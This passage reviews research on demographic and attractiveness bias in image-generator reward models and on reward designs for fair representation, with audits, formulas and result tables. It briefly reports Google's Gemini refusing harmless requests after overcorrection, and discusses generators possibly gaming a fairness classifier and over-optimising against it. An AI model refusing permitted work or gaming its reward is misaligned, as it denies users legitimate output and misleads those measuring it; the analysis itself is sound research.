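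In one experiment, each prompt described a person in an everyday situation, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike, and specified the person's gender and often their race. A classifier checked the pictures for sexual content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible person that was bare skin also rose, 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some pictures, optimisation removed clothing or added sexualised poses, though neither change was in the prompt. Optimising for ImageReward or the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men in flagged pictures, but with only one of the three generators.

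PickScore learned from anonymous users who were choosing pictures for themselves. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in PickScore's training dataset, so the choices evidently included sexual pictures. If users who wanted sexual pictures tended to pick the most revealing one, PickScore may have learned to reward bare skin even in pictures of people eating pizza, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

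A second experiment used prompts that left race and gender open, such as one for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for noise from which this prompt would produce, say, an Asian woman. They then optimised that noise for each reward and used a classifier to compare the person depicted before and after.

| Reward | Non-White people whom the classifier labelled White afterwards |
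|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who started out White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women to men, and CLIP more than 26%.

The generator's defaults might explain part of this shift. If it usually depicts a doctor as White, noise that yields an Asian woman may be unusual, and almost any change to that noise could return the picture to the default. But when the researchers reversed the procedure to lower the score, most people who were not White did not become White. The shift therefore seems to depend on whether the score is raised or lowered, as well as on the disturbance to the noise.

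Comparing one reward with another is harder. The experiments used ReNO's default weights: 5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. Different weights make sense because the scores have different scales, but they don't guarantee that each reward had equal influence on the images. HPSv2's 89% may partly reflect a stronger influence. These percentages also don't predict how far a fine-tuned generator would shift, because fine-tuning, unlike noise optimisation, changes the network and usually includes a KL penalty.

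### Comparing matched pictures of different people

To find out why the optimised pictures changed, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures designed to differ only in the race or gender of the person shown. With the scores rescaled to a common spread, they fitted

score ≈ b₀ + b₁ × race + b₂ × gender + b₃ × (race × gender).

If a score measured only picture quality, b₁, b₂ and b₃ should be close to zero for well-matched pictures, but they often weren't. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions but much lower for unflattering ones. HPSv2 thus appears to favour White faces whatever the prompt, while VQAScore seems to have learned which descriptions people associate with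 which faces.

Gender affected the scores most when the prompt named an occupation. Faces tended to score higher when their gender matched that of most US workers in the occupation. However, men's faces still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher in mostly male ones. The differences were smaller in pictures that showed a uniform or workplace, perhaps because these gave better evidence of the person's job.

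Matched pictures never match perfectly, and Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that theirs sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The pictures are also synthetic, so if the program that made them renders White faces more convincingly, a scorer that measures only rendering quality will rank those faces higher. Race is particularly difficult to vary alone, because there is no fact about what the same face would look like if the person belonged to another race.

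The bias could come from the people whose choices trained the scorers. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of bias in video generators, also analyses datasets of human choices between images. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, it found gender and racial preferences in the data used to train both HPSv2 and PickScore. But annotators choose between generated images, so their apparent preferences for some groups may partly reflect how well the generator draws each group.

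### Why attractive faces score well

Mannering and colleagues avoided some of that mixing in their ranking experiment by comparing real photographs. Participants tended to rank more attractive faces higher, whether they were judging quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). But they rated attractiveness only after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

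To see whether this could distort a leaderboard, the researchers simulated one using the participants' choices. They paired less attractive real faces (with an average attractiveness rating of 34 out of 100) with more attractive generated ones (68). In 10,000 simulated tournaments, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose the pairs to produce a contrast, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward attractiveness, but not how much any existing one does.

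They then tested reward models on edited faces. They used a network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, from bushy eyebrows to double chins, one at a time in 100 photographs, making 16,000 pictures. The correlations below show how closely the score followed the strength of an edit when the caption was "a photo of a face".

| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Strongest other correlation |
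|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

"Attractive" was the attribute most strongly tied to the score for every model in the table except ImageReward. It was not among the top five for the LAION predictor or CLIP. Several of these preference models started from CLIP, so they probably learned this association from people's choices rather than from CLIP.

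Editing a face to make it more "attractive" could also make it younger, slimmer or better lit, and changing the shape of the eyes could change how people perceive its race. Mannering and colleagues therefore checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs and found a correlation of 0.35 between its scores and people's judgements of attractiveness. Attractiveness therefore influences HPSv3, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores among photographs.

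Training can amplify even a modest influence. When the researchers fine-tuned one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore, predicted attractiveness rose and the faces became younger and more feminine. The PickScore-trained generator also often turned non-White faces into White ones. The researchers also used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score of pictures made from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". One generator followed the prompt well at first, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds the average was 0.87, even though HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt.

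In a smaller ReNO test with 300 pictures of faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues saw many changes in the opposite direction, but they used ImageReward and CLIP on prompts about occupations. Aesthetic rewards therefore don't always shift gender in the same direction. One preference model may give feminine faces higher scores when the prompt asks for a face, while another may give men higher scores when the prompt asks for a pilot.

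### Lightening and darkening the same face

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found a seemingly contrary result. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and made the skin lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 units on a standard lightness scale, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The LAION predictor and PickScore scored the original above both the lighter and darker versions, whereas a scorer that preferred light skin should give higher scores as the skin gets lighter.

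A control experiment applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. Both scorers lowered their scores about as much as when the skin was changed. They therefore seem to penalise departures from the original photograph. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, but the name doesn't fit every alteration, since PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures.

Xu repeated the experiment on 54 generated faces and also measured the skin tones a system would select by keeping the highest-scoring of four edited pictures. The results are in degrees on a scale dermatologists use, and a negative number means the selected skin was darker than in a random selection.

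| Scorer | Did the original real photograph score highest? | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Yes | −26.1° | +0.2° (could be chance) |
| PickScore | Yes | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | No | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | Not clearly | −0.2° (could be chance) | −1.3° (could be chance) |

The LAION predictor's scores strongly favoured dark skin on generated faces but not on real ones. Xu attributes this to how the generator renders different skin tones, which is a good reason to be careful about auditing with matched synthetic pictures alone.

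But Xu's result doesn't contradict the finding that some rewards favour White people. Suppose the score of a photograph is

s = g − k × d²,

where g depends on who is in the picture, d is the change in skin lightness, and k is positive. The original has d = 0 and scores g. Xu measured how far each edited version scored from its own original, which is −k × d². The term g cancels. One person's photograph could start at 6 and another's at 5, and the two curves would look identical. If g were higher for White people, this experiment could not detect it, whereas a comparison of different people could.

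Perceived race also involves hair, facial features and much else that a change in lightness doesn't alter. Xu says the experiment neither confirms nor refutes Abdel Magid and colleagues' results for racial groups.

The two audits' findings also overlap less than the title of Xu's paper suggests. The preference for the original was clear for the LAION predictor and PickScore, whereas HPSv2 and ImageReward produced the strongest shift towards White people. Xu treats HPSv2's response to skin lightness as negligible because it was tens of times smaller than the LAION predictor's. This comparison is misleading if it uses raw scores, as it appears to. The LAION predictor predicts ratings from 1 to 10, but in Mannering and colleagues' tests the scores from HPSv2.1, a close relative of HPSv2, were around 0.3 and typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02. A small difference in HPSv2's scores can still decide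 which picture wins, as its shift of 4.3° towards lighter skin shows.

Whether real or generated faces make the better test depends on how a developer will use the score. A filter for training data mostly scores photographs, so Xu's real faces are more relevant there. Fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling score generated pictures, so generated faces are more relevant for those uses. If a generator draws dark-skinned people badly and the reward penalises bad drawing, training will make those people rarer, even though the scorer is responding to the rendering and not to skin colour.

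Scoring standardised photographs of many real people who had reported their own race could distinguish between these explanations. The Chicago Face Database contains such photographs, but Abdel Magid and colleagues used it only to build their classifier.

### How far to trust the classifiers

Most of these audits rely on a program to classify the people in each generated picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to encode the Chicago portraits, averaged the encodings for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. The method measures resemblance to people who identified themselves as members of each group, but it assigns one of the eight labels even to a face that most viewers would find ambiguous.

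A classifier that made the same mistakes before and after optimisation could not by itself produce a shift of 80 or 90%, but it would be more worrying if optimisation changed the mistakes. The invisible changes that can raise a picture's score might also move its CLIP encoding towards the White average, particularly when the reward is built on CLIP too. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because ImageReward is built on a different network and still produced a 76% shift, and the published examples show visibly different people. People could check how much of the shift is real by labelling a random sample of pictures from before and after optimisation.

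The classifier for sexual content has a similar weakness, because it may flag a bare shoulder on a woman sooner than on a man. The separate measurement of bare skin doesn't depend on what anyone considers sexual, and it also rose more for women.

Measuring skin tone instead of race introduces other errors. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried it and found the results too sensitive to lighting. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators from Google and OpenAI, found that women's skin measured darker than men's across models and prompts. The likely reason is that the generators often gave women blush and other warm-toned make-up. An auditor who saw only the measurements might conclude that the generators depicted more dark-skinned women.

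### Correcting the reward model

Besides changing the instructions to annotators, Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards attractive faces from the scores of a finished reward model. A second network predicts the attractiveness A of the face, and the corrected score is

S′ = S + b₀ × A + b₁.

The method chooses b₀ and b₁ to keep S′ close to the original score S while making A as uninformative about S′ as possible. For example, suppose b₀ is −1 and b₁ is 0. A portrait with a score of 8.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 7.1. Another with a score of 7.6 and an attractiveness of 0.4 drops to 7.2 and now ranks higher.

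The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correlation fell for all four reward models, but sometimes remained above 0.1.

A lower correlation doesn't show that the corrected score is a better reward. If the pictures with attractive faces were also better made, the correction would remove some of the credit for being well made. A generator trained on the corrected score might also learn to fool the attractiveness predictor, as generators do with reward models. The published tests measured scores on existing pictures, so they don't show whether either problem occurs in training.

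The correction also depends on whose judgements of attractiveness the second network learned from. Part of its training data was SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces with beauty ratings. *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) applied two beauty predictors, one trained on SCUT-FBP5500 and the other on a dataset called MEBeauty, to the same collection of faces. Of seven groups, East Asian faces had the third-lowest average score from the first predictor and the highest from the second. The differences were small, but subtracting an attractiveness estimate that is biased against a group biases the corrected score in that group's favour, and vice versa.

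Reducing one bias may leave another in place. In the facial edits, ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness of the five preference models, perhaps because its annotators had to consider accuracy and harmlessness. It still turned three-quarters of the people who were not White into White people. A developer who tested only for attractiveness would have considered it the safest of the five.

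### Why the two objectives are not independent

A developer might hope to choose an aesthetic reward first and deal with representation separately. The formula for optimal training with a KL penalty shows why that doesn't work. Such training multiplies the probability of each picture by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Adding up the pictures that show a particular group gives

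new share = old share × (the group's average of exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Training leaves the mix of people unchanged only if that average is the same for every group.

Suppose half the doctors in a generator's pictures are women, and the aesthetic reward is 0.2 higher for pictures of men. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of getting a man by exp(2), or about 7.4. Men then appear in 88% of the pictures, even though nobody gave the generator an instruction about gender.

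This can happen even when both groups have the same average score. Suppose every picture of a woman scores 5, while half the pictures of men score 4.8 and the other half 5.2. With β at 0.1, the share of pictures showing men still rises from 50% to 79%, because the exponential gives so much weight to those that score 5.2. An audit that compared only the groups' average scores would miss the shift.

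A reward that met the condition exactly would preserve the original generator's mix of people. That mix came from training data that may already have been filtered for aesthetics. So every aesthetic reward leads to some mix of people, even if the developer never chose a target distribution.

An aesthetic reward also affects what a later fairness reward can do. If the generator whose pictures of men score 0.2 higher is given a bonus of 0.1 for every picture of a woman, women make up 27% of the doctors it depicts. The same bonus would have raised their share to 73% if the aesthetic score had treated pictures of women and men alike.

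## How can fair representation be written as a reward?

To reward fair representation, a developer has to choose a target distribution, measure how far a set of pictures is from it, and turn that distance into scores for training. A fixed bonus for every picture of a woman raises women's share of the doctors pictured, but it doesn't specify what that share should be.

### Four targets for one doctor

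Suppose women make up 51% of a country's adults and 40% of its doctors. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", women would appear in 50 of every 100 pictures if the target were equal shares, 51 if it were their share of the population, and 40 if it were their share of doctors. For "a photo of a doctor in 1850", historically accurate pictures would show hardly any women.

Equal shares and population shares are nearly the same for gender, but they can differ greatly for race. With five racial categories, a group that makes up 5% of the population would get 20% of the pictures under equal shares. A group's equal share also depends on how researchers define the categories. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fairness in image generators, uses Asian, Black, Indian, White and "Others", and puts Latino and Middle Eastern people together in the last category. Onoda and colleagues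 use White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. Latino people therefore get 20% of the pictures under Onoda and colleagues' categories, but share 20% with Middle Eastern people under *HoloFair*'s.

Each target has a reasonable defence. Workforce shares accurately describe who practises medicine, but they also reproduce the effects of past barriers to entering the profession. Equal shares avoid this, but they mislead viewers who take the pictures as evidence about the profession. Some viewers probably do, since Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. These studies suggest the choice of target matters, but they don't show which target is right.

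Most researchers don't defend the target they use. Smith and colleagues ask them to explain why they chose it and what it sacrifices. They also ask anyone who claims to have achieved fairness to state how far from the target is still acceptable. Without that limit, any move toward the target can pass for success. In one audit they describe, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

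### A target applied without context

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for generating pictures of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to depict White people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

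In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan accepted that some pictures were inaccurate or offensive. He explained that Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

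A varied group is a defensible response to the prompt "a soldier", but not to "a German soldier in 1943". Google needed a rule for which prompts the target covers. Replacing equal shares with workforce shares could not have fixed the problem, because the makeup of a modern army would also be wrong for 1943. Any technique that applies one target to every picture of people has the same problem, whether it uses a reward or rewrites the prompt.

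In its 2025 tests, OpenAI made this distinction by expecting no variation for "The founding fathers". The distinction is harder to make for "a doctor in a Victorian hospital", because it requires some knowledge of history, and for "a village healer", because people may disagree about whether the words imply a particular group.

### Measuring the distance from equal shares

Onoda and colleagues use a measure called the Fairness Score:

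F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D)).

D is the number of groups and p_d is the share of pictures showing group d. The sum adds up how far each group's share is from an equal share. The denominator is the largest value the sum can take, which occurs when every picture shows the same group, so F runs from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues use normalised entropy:

h = −Σ p_d log p_d / log D.

Entropy is high when the next picture's group is hard to predict. Dividing by log D scales h to run from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups have equal shares.

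| Men and women in 100 pictures | Fairness Score | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 95 and 5 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing ten women with ten men lowers the Fairness Score by 0.2 in any row of the table where women are not the majority. Entropy falls by only 0.03 when the split moves from 50:50 to 60:40, but by 0.47 when men replace the last ten women. Chen and colleagues chose entropy because they consider erasing a group much worse than under-representing it.

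The target in both formulas is equal shares, so a generator that exactly matched a workforce with 40% women would have a Fairness Score of only 0.8.

HoloFair measures gender, age and race, and combines the three entropies with a geometric mean:

(h_gender × h_age × h_race)^(1/3).

An ordinary average would let a good result for gender make up for a bad one for race. The generator Harmon has entropies of 0.98 for gender, 0.65 for age and 0.24 for race, and the generator Bagel has 0.83, 0.55 and 0.51. Their ordinary averages are almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.63, but Harmon's geometric mean is 0.53 and Bagel's is 0.62, because Harmon's pictures show so little racial variety. A generator that showed only one race would have a geometric mean of almost zero, however well it balanced gender and age.

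Chen and colleagues repeat the calculation for prompts that describe the person with one of nine adjectives, such as "aggressive", "poor" or "professional". They take the tenth percentile of those results, which is close to the worst case, and combine it with the result for neutral prompts using another geometric mean. Stable Diffusion XL scored highest of eight generators on neutral prompts, at 0.82, but scored only 0.29 on the prompts with adjectives.

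The Fairness Score can hide a similar problem when researchers pool pictures from many prompts. If a generator made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, the pool could still have equal numbers of women and men. Onoda and colleagues' results for the generator FLUX.1-dev suggest a milder version of this. Men appeared in 65% of its pictures across 200 occupations, but only 52% of the occupations had both genders among their 16 pictures. If each picture had a 65% chance of showing a man, whatever the occupation, about 99.9% of occupations would have had both. So the generator must show some occupations as almost entirely male or almost entirely female.

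### Why scoring pictures one at a time does not produce balance

Suppose a single-image reward averages r_W for pictures of women and r_M for pictures of men, and let q be women's share. The generator's average reward is

q × r_W + (1 − q) × r_M = r_M + q × (r_W − r_M).

This is linear in q, so the reward is highest at all women or all men, or it is the same for every mix. For the reward to peak only at a mix such as 50% or 40%, a picture's score must depend on the other pictures.

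A KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear in a group's share of the images, so a developer could tune a single-image bonus to reach a chosen share for one prompt. Suppose the original generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of doctors. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a bonus of 0.22 for each woman multiplies the odds by nine and produces an even split. But if the generator shows women in 90% of its pictures of nurses, the same bonus raises their share to 99%. The developer would need a different bonus for each prompt and would have to recalculate them all after changing the aesthetic reward or the penalty.

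Onoda and colleagues tried training a generator with gender scores for single images. Their classifier gave each image a probability for "male" and another for "female", which added up to one. Raising one lowered the other by the same amount, so the two training signals cancelled exactly and the generator didn't change.

### Giving each picture a target group

An early solution came from Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, who let the developer specify any target distribution. Their distributional alignment loss works as follows:

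1. The generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
3. The program draws as many group labels as there are pictures, at random from the target distribution.
4. It matches the labels to the pictures so that the classifier's estimates have to change as little as possible in total. This kind of matching is called optimal transport.
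5. It averages the matching over many random draws, which gives the probability that each picture should show each group.
6. Each picture's most probable group becomes its target, and training raises the classifier's probability for that group. The program ignores pictures whose target is too uncertain.

Suppose a batch of generated images shows eight doctors, six men and two women, and the target is equal shares. If eight labels are drawn at random with equal odds, at least two are "woman" 96% of the time, so both women keep that label as their target. At least three are "woman" 86% of the time, so the man whose face the classifier rates closest to a woman's gets "woman" as his target, with 86% confidence. The next closest man gets the same target with 64% confidence, and the other four keep "man". If the developer ignores targets below 80% confidence, training pushes only one man in this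 batch towards looking like a woman.

The random draws matter because small batches vary by chance. A perfectly balanced generator produces a split of 6:2 or more lopsided in 29% of batches of eight. If the program required exactly four women in every batch, it would keep correcting a generator that was already balanced.

The target for each picture depends on the rest of the batch, so this loss avoids the straight-line problem. It uses the slope of the classifier's output with respect to the picture, much as DRaFT uses the slope of an aesthetic score. Shen and colleagues found that the exact slope, passed back through all the steps that make a picture, became so large and erratic that a test loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds, so they used an adjusted version.

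One further term keeps each new picture similar to the one the original generator makes from the same noise, and another keeps faces similar to real ones. The first is more selective than a KL penalty. It is strong when the original picture already shows the target group, weaker when it doesn't, and weakest on the face, where the change has to happen.

Shen and colleagues report much less gender and racial bias for prompts about occupations. They also produced a 75:25 mix of young and old people while balancing gender and race, so the method doesn't require equal shares. Training only the part of the generator that processes the prompt reduced bias effectively and did less damage to image quality.

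### Rewarding pictures of the rarer group

Chen and colleagues introduced Fair-GRPO, which doesn't need a slope. It counts the people in a batch and rewards each picture according to how rare its group is. If N is the number of pictures in the batch and N_k the number that show group k, each picture of that group gets

r = log((N − N_k) / N_k).

If six pictures show men and two show women, each picture of a man gets a reward of log(2/6), about −1.10, and each picture of a woman gets log(6/2), about +1.10. Group-relative training then makes the steps that led to the pictures of women more probable and those that led to the pictures of men less probable. With four of each, every picture gets log(4/4), which is zero.

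If five racial categories had equal shares, every picture would get a reward of log(4), so the method subtracts the average across categories to make the reward zero at balance. It also limits rewards to between −5 and 5, because a group with one picture in a large batch would otherwise dominate training. It then adds the rewards for gender, age and race. For unequal targets, the developer can use log(N × t_k / N_k), where t_k is the group's target share. If the target is 40% women, each picture of a man in the same batch gets −0.22 and each picture of a woman gets +0.47.

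The counts do not help if the rare group is missing from a batch. A generator that shows women in 5% of its pictures produces no women in about 36% of batches of 20, the size that Chen and colleagues used. Every picture in such a batch gets the same reward for gender, so the batch cannot train the generator to show more women.

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion this way, with a KL penalty. They measured quality with CLIP-Score (how well a picture matches its prompt), PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

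| Generator | HoloFair's overall fairness score | CLIP-Score | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.220 | 0.208 | 5.79 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.79 | 0.224 | 0.207 | 5.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.52 | 0.229 | 0.212 | 5.79 |
| With ordinary training on HoloFair's face dataset | 0.62 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 5.34 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.68 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 5.76 |

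On the newer generator, Fair-GRPO improved fairness more than ordinary training did and lowered aesthetic quality much less. The paper's text reports a drop in aesthetic score of 0.0019, but its table shows about 0.03. Either drop is small, since the score predicts ratings from 1 to 10.

Aesthetic scores depend on who is in a picture, so showing one group more often can lower the average without making any picture worse. The paper's measure of realism improved after training, but it has a similar weakness. It compares the generator's pictures with real faces chosen partly for demographic balance, so a more balanced mix of people could improve the result without making the pictures more realistic.

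The overall fairness score also doesn't show that gender balance worsened for some words. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, gender entropy for "aggressive" rose from 0.05 to 0.45, so the rarer gender went from roughly 0.5% of pictures to 9%. But entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for "professional", where the rarer gender dropped from about 27% to 21%, and from 0.40 to 0.31 for "successful", where it dropped from about 8% to 5.5%. Chen and colleagues present pictures for "professional" as an example of near-equal gender shares, which the full results don't support. A developer interested in pictures of doctors would probably care more about "professional" and "successful" than about "aggressive".

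### Did the generator learn to fool the classifier?

A generator might hack a fairness reward, for example by making faces that the classifier mislabels. Chen and colleagues checked for this by plotting the reward during training against HoloFair's fairness score on separate prompts. Both rose steadily, and they concluded that the generator had become fairer.

This check rules out the possibility that the generator learned only to handle the training prompts, but faces could still be mislabelled, because the same classifier computes both the reward and the fairness score. The classifier got all three labels right for 90% of 518 pictures from ordinary generators, but that test doesn't show whether it stays accurate on pictures from a generator trained to raise the reward.

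Onoda and colleagues provide a more independent test of the count reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with it, using CLIP to label race, and then also measured the result with a vision-language model and FairFace, a classifier for real faces. The Fairness Score rose from 0.42 to 0.48 according to CLIP, from 0.49 to 0.56 according to FairFace and from 0.29 to 0.39 according to the vision-language model. The gain was modest but appeared on all three measures. It doesn't directly confirm or refute Chen and colleagues' numbers, because the classifier, prompts and fairness measure were all different.

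### Rewarding the clearest example of each group

Onoda and colleagues' own method, MultiMaxPO, rewards a set of k pictures for including every group. It finds the highest score in the set for each group and adds these scores together.

Suppose each picture clearly shows one group, and q is the probability that it shows a woman. The probability that none of k pictures shows a woman is (1 − q)^k, so the probability that at least one does is

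1 − (1 − q)^k.

For men it is 1 − q^k. The average reward is the sum of the two, which is the average number of genders in a set.

| Women's share | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.18 | 1.41 |

With one picture per set, every mix gets the same reward, as the straight-line argument predicts. With larger sets, equal shares get the most. Calculus shows why this holds for any number of groups. A small increase in a group's share q raises its probability of appearing at a rate of

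k × (1 − q)^(k − 1),

which is greater for rarer groups. Moving some probability from a common group to a rare one therefore raises the total until all the shares are equal.

Training also has to assign credit to individual pictures. In the simplest version, a picture gets credit for a group only if it has the highest score for that group, and the credit is its lead over the runner-up. Suppose a classifier gives four pictures of doctors probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of showing a woman. The first gets 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, for women. The last two tie for men at 0.9, and neither gets credit because the set would be just as good without one of them. The actual method makes 16 pictures per prompt and averages such comparisons over many smaller sets.

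Unlike counting, this can work when the rare group is missing. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, counting would give four men, but MultiMaxPO would still give the first picture a credit of 0.2. Onoda and colleagues think such partial evidence helps explain why their method does better. It can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of the competing rewards also used probabilities and did no better than counting.

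MultiMaxPO is less convenient for unequal targets. A developer can give the groups different weights, but the resulting shares don't always match them. With weights of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, the best share of women is 40% for sets of two, but about 47% for sets of five. As the sets get larger, the shares become more equal whatever the weights.

### Fairness and quality on the same pictures

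Onoda and colleagues compared these methods on 200 occupations that they had not used in training, with 16 pictures for each. The table gives results for the five racial categories on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FairImagen and Weak Guidance intervene while the generator makes a picture, without further training. The PickScore values are on a different scale from those in Chen and colleagues' results.

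| Method | Fairness Score (CLIP, used in training) | Fairness Score (FairFace) | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.731 | 5.42 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |
| Single-image scores | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.769 | 5.28 | 0.218 |
| Count reward | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.784 | 5.43 | 0.222 |
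| MultiMaxPO | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO had the highest fairness and quality scores. Weak Guidance came close on fairness, but its pictures matched their prompts much less well. This may be partly because the researchers chose the settings that gave it the highest Fairness Score.

These results are evidence that fairness and beauty don't have to conflict, at least in portraits from this generator. They don't show that fairness improves beauty, because MultiMaxPO also reduced the share of pictures without a detectable face from 4.4% to 1.4%, and clearer faces may explain some of the higher quality scores.

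A Fairness Score of 0.77 still leaves large gaps. In one training run, the share of pictures that FairFace labelled as showing White people fell from 57% to 27%, while the share for Black people rose from 3% to 8%, well short of the 20% target. The share for Latino people rose from 24% to 31%, further from the target.

A user who types one prompt would also see less improvement than the pooled score suggests. With MultiMaxPO, all five racial categories appeared among the 16 pictures for 19% of occupations, up from 9%. A generator that gave each category an equal chance would achieve this for 86%. The count reward reached 17% and single-image scores 16%, so MultiMaxPO's advantage nearly disappears on this measure. Its advantage over the count reward was larger for the ten combinations of race and gender, where the rarest appeared for 24% of occupations, compared with 17% for the count reward.

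The improvement also depended on the prompt's wording. The FairFace score rose only from 0.33 to 0.45 when the prompt was "a professional headshot of a" followed by the occupation. A developer who tested only one phrasing could overestimate how fair the generator would be in use.

Onoda and colleagues found a more serious failure when they trained FLUX.1-dev for gender balance. The training prompts asked for "a person", and in a sample of them, 91% of the people the original model generated were women, so training pushed it towards men. But on the occupation prompts, 65% of the people it generated were already men. Training with the count reward raised that share to 71%, while MultiMaxPO left it at 65%. Like Google's mistake with Gemini, this failure came from applying a correction that suited some prompts to others that needed a different one. When they trained on prompts about other occupations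 instead, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score from 0.71 to 0.80.

Onoda and colleagues' results show over-optimisation as the set size, k, increases. When k rose from 5 to 13, the score from CLIP, which also supplied the reward, rose from 0.66 to 0.70. The FairFace score fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76, so the larger sets would have looked better without the other classifiers.

### Categories and the classifiers that assign them

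All these rewards depend on someone listing the groups in advance. The gender categories are male and female, so they leave out non-binary people. Onoda and colleagues have no category for Middle Eastern people, so a generator could get the maximum reward without ever showing one. The same could happen with HoloFair if a generator fills the category "Others" with Latino people. Chen and colleagues merged Latino and Middle Eastern people into this category because annotators agreed least about these two groups and classifiers made more mistakes on them. Merging them makes the count more reliable, but it disadvantages people whom the classifiers already handle badly.

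Balancing each attribute separately can also leave combinations missing. A set of pictures could be half women and have equal shares of five races, and still include no Black women. Fair-GRPO balances attributes separately, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. MultiMaxPO can treat each combination as a group, but five races, two genders and three age groups make 30 combinations. A set needs at least 30 pictures to include them all, and MultiMaxPO needs more than 30 for each training prompt.

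Defenders of fixed categories can reply that refusing to count would leave the original skew in place. The five categories are crude, but they were enough to show that FairFace labelled only 3% of the people in Onoda and colleagues' original pictures as Black. This reply justifies using the categories to find a problem, but it gives less support to defining fairness as equal counts, because training then ignores everyone the categories leave out.

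Classifier errors can push the generator away from balance. Onoda and colleagues tested their CLIP classifier on 500 real photographs of White people, and it labelled 212 of them Latino. If a generator showed the two groups equally often, this classifier would count too many Latino people and too few White people, so a reward for balance would favour generating more images of White people.

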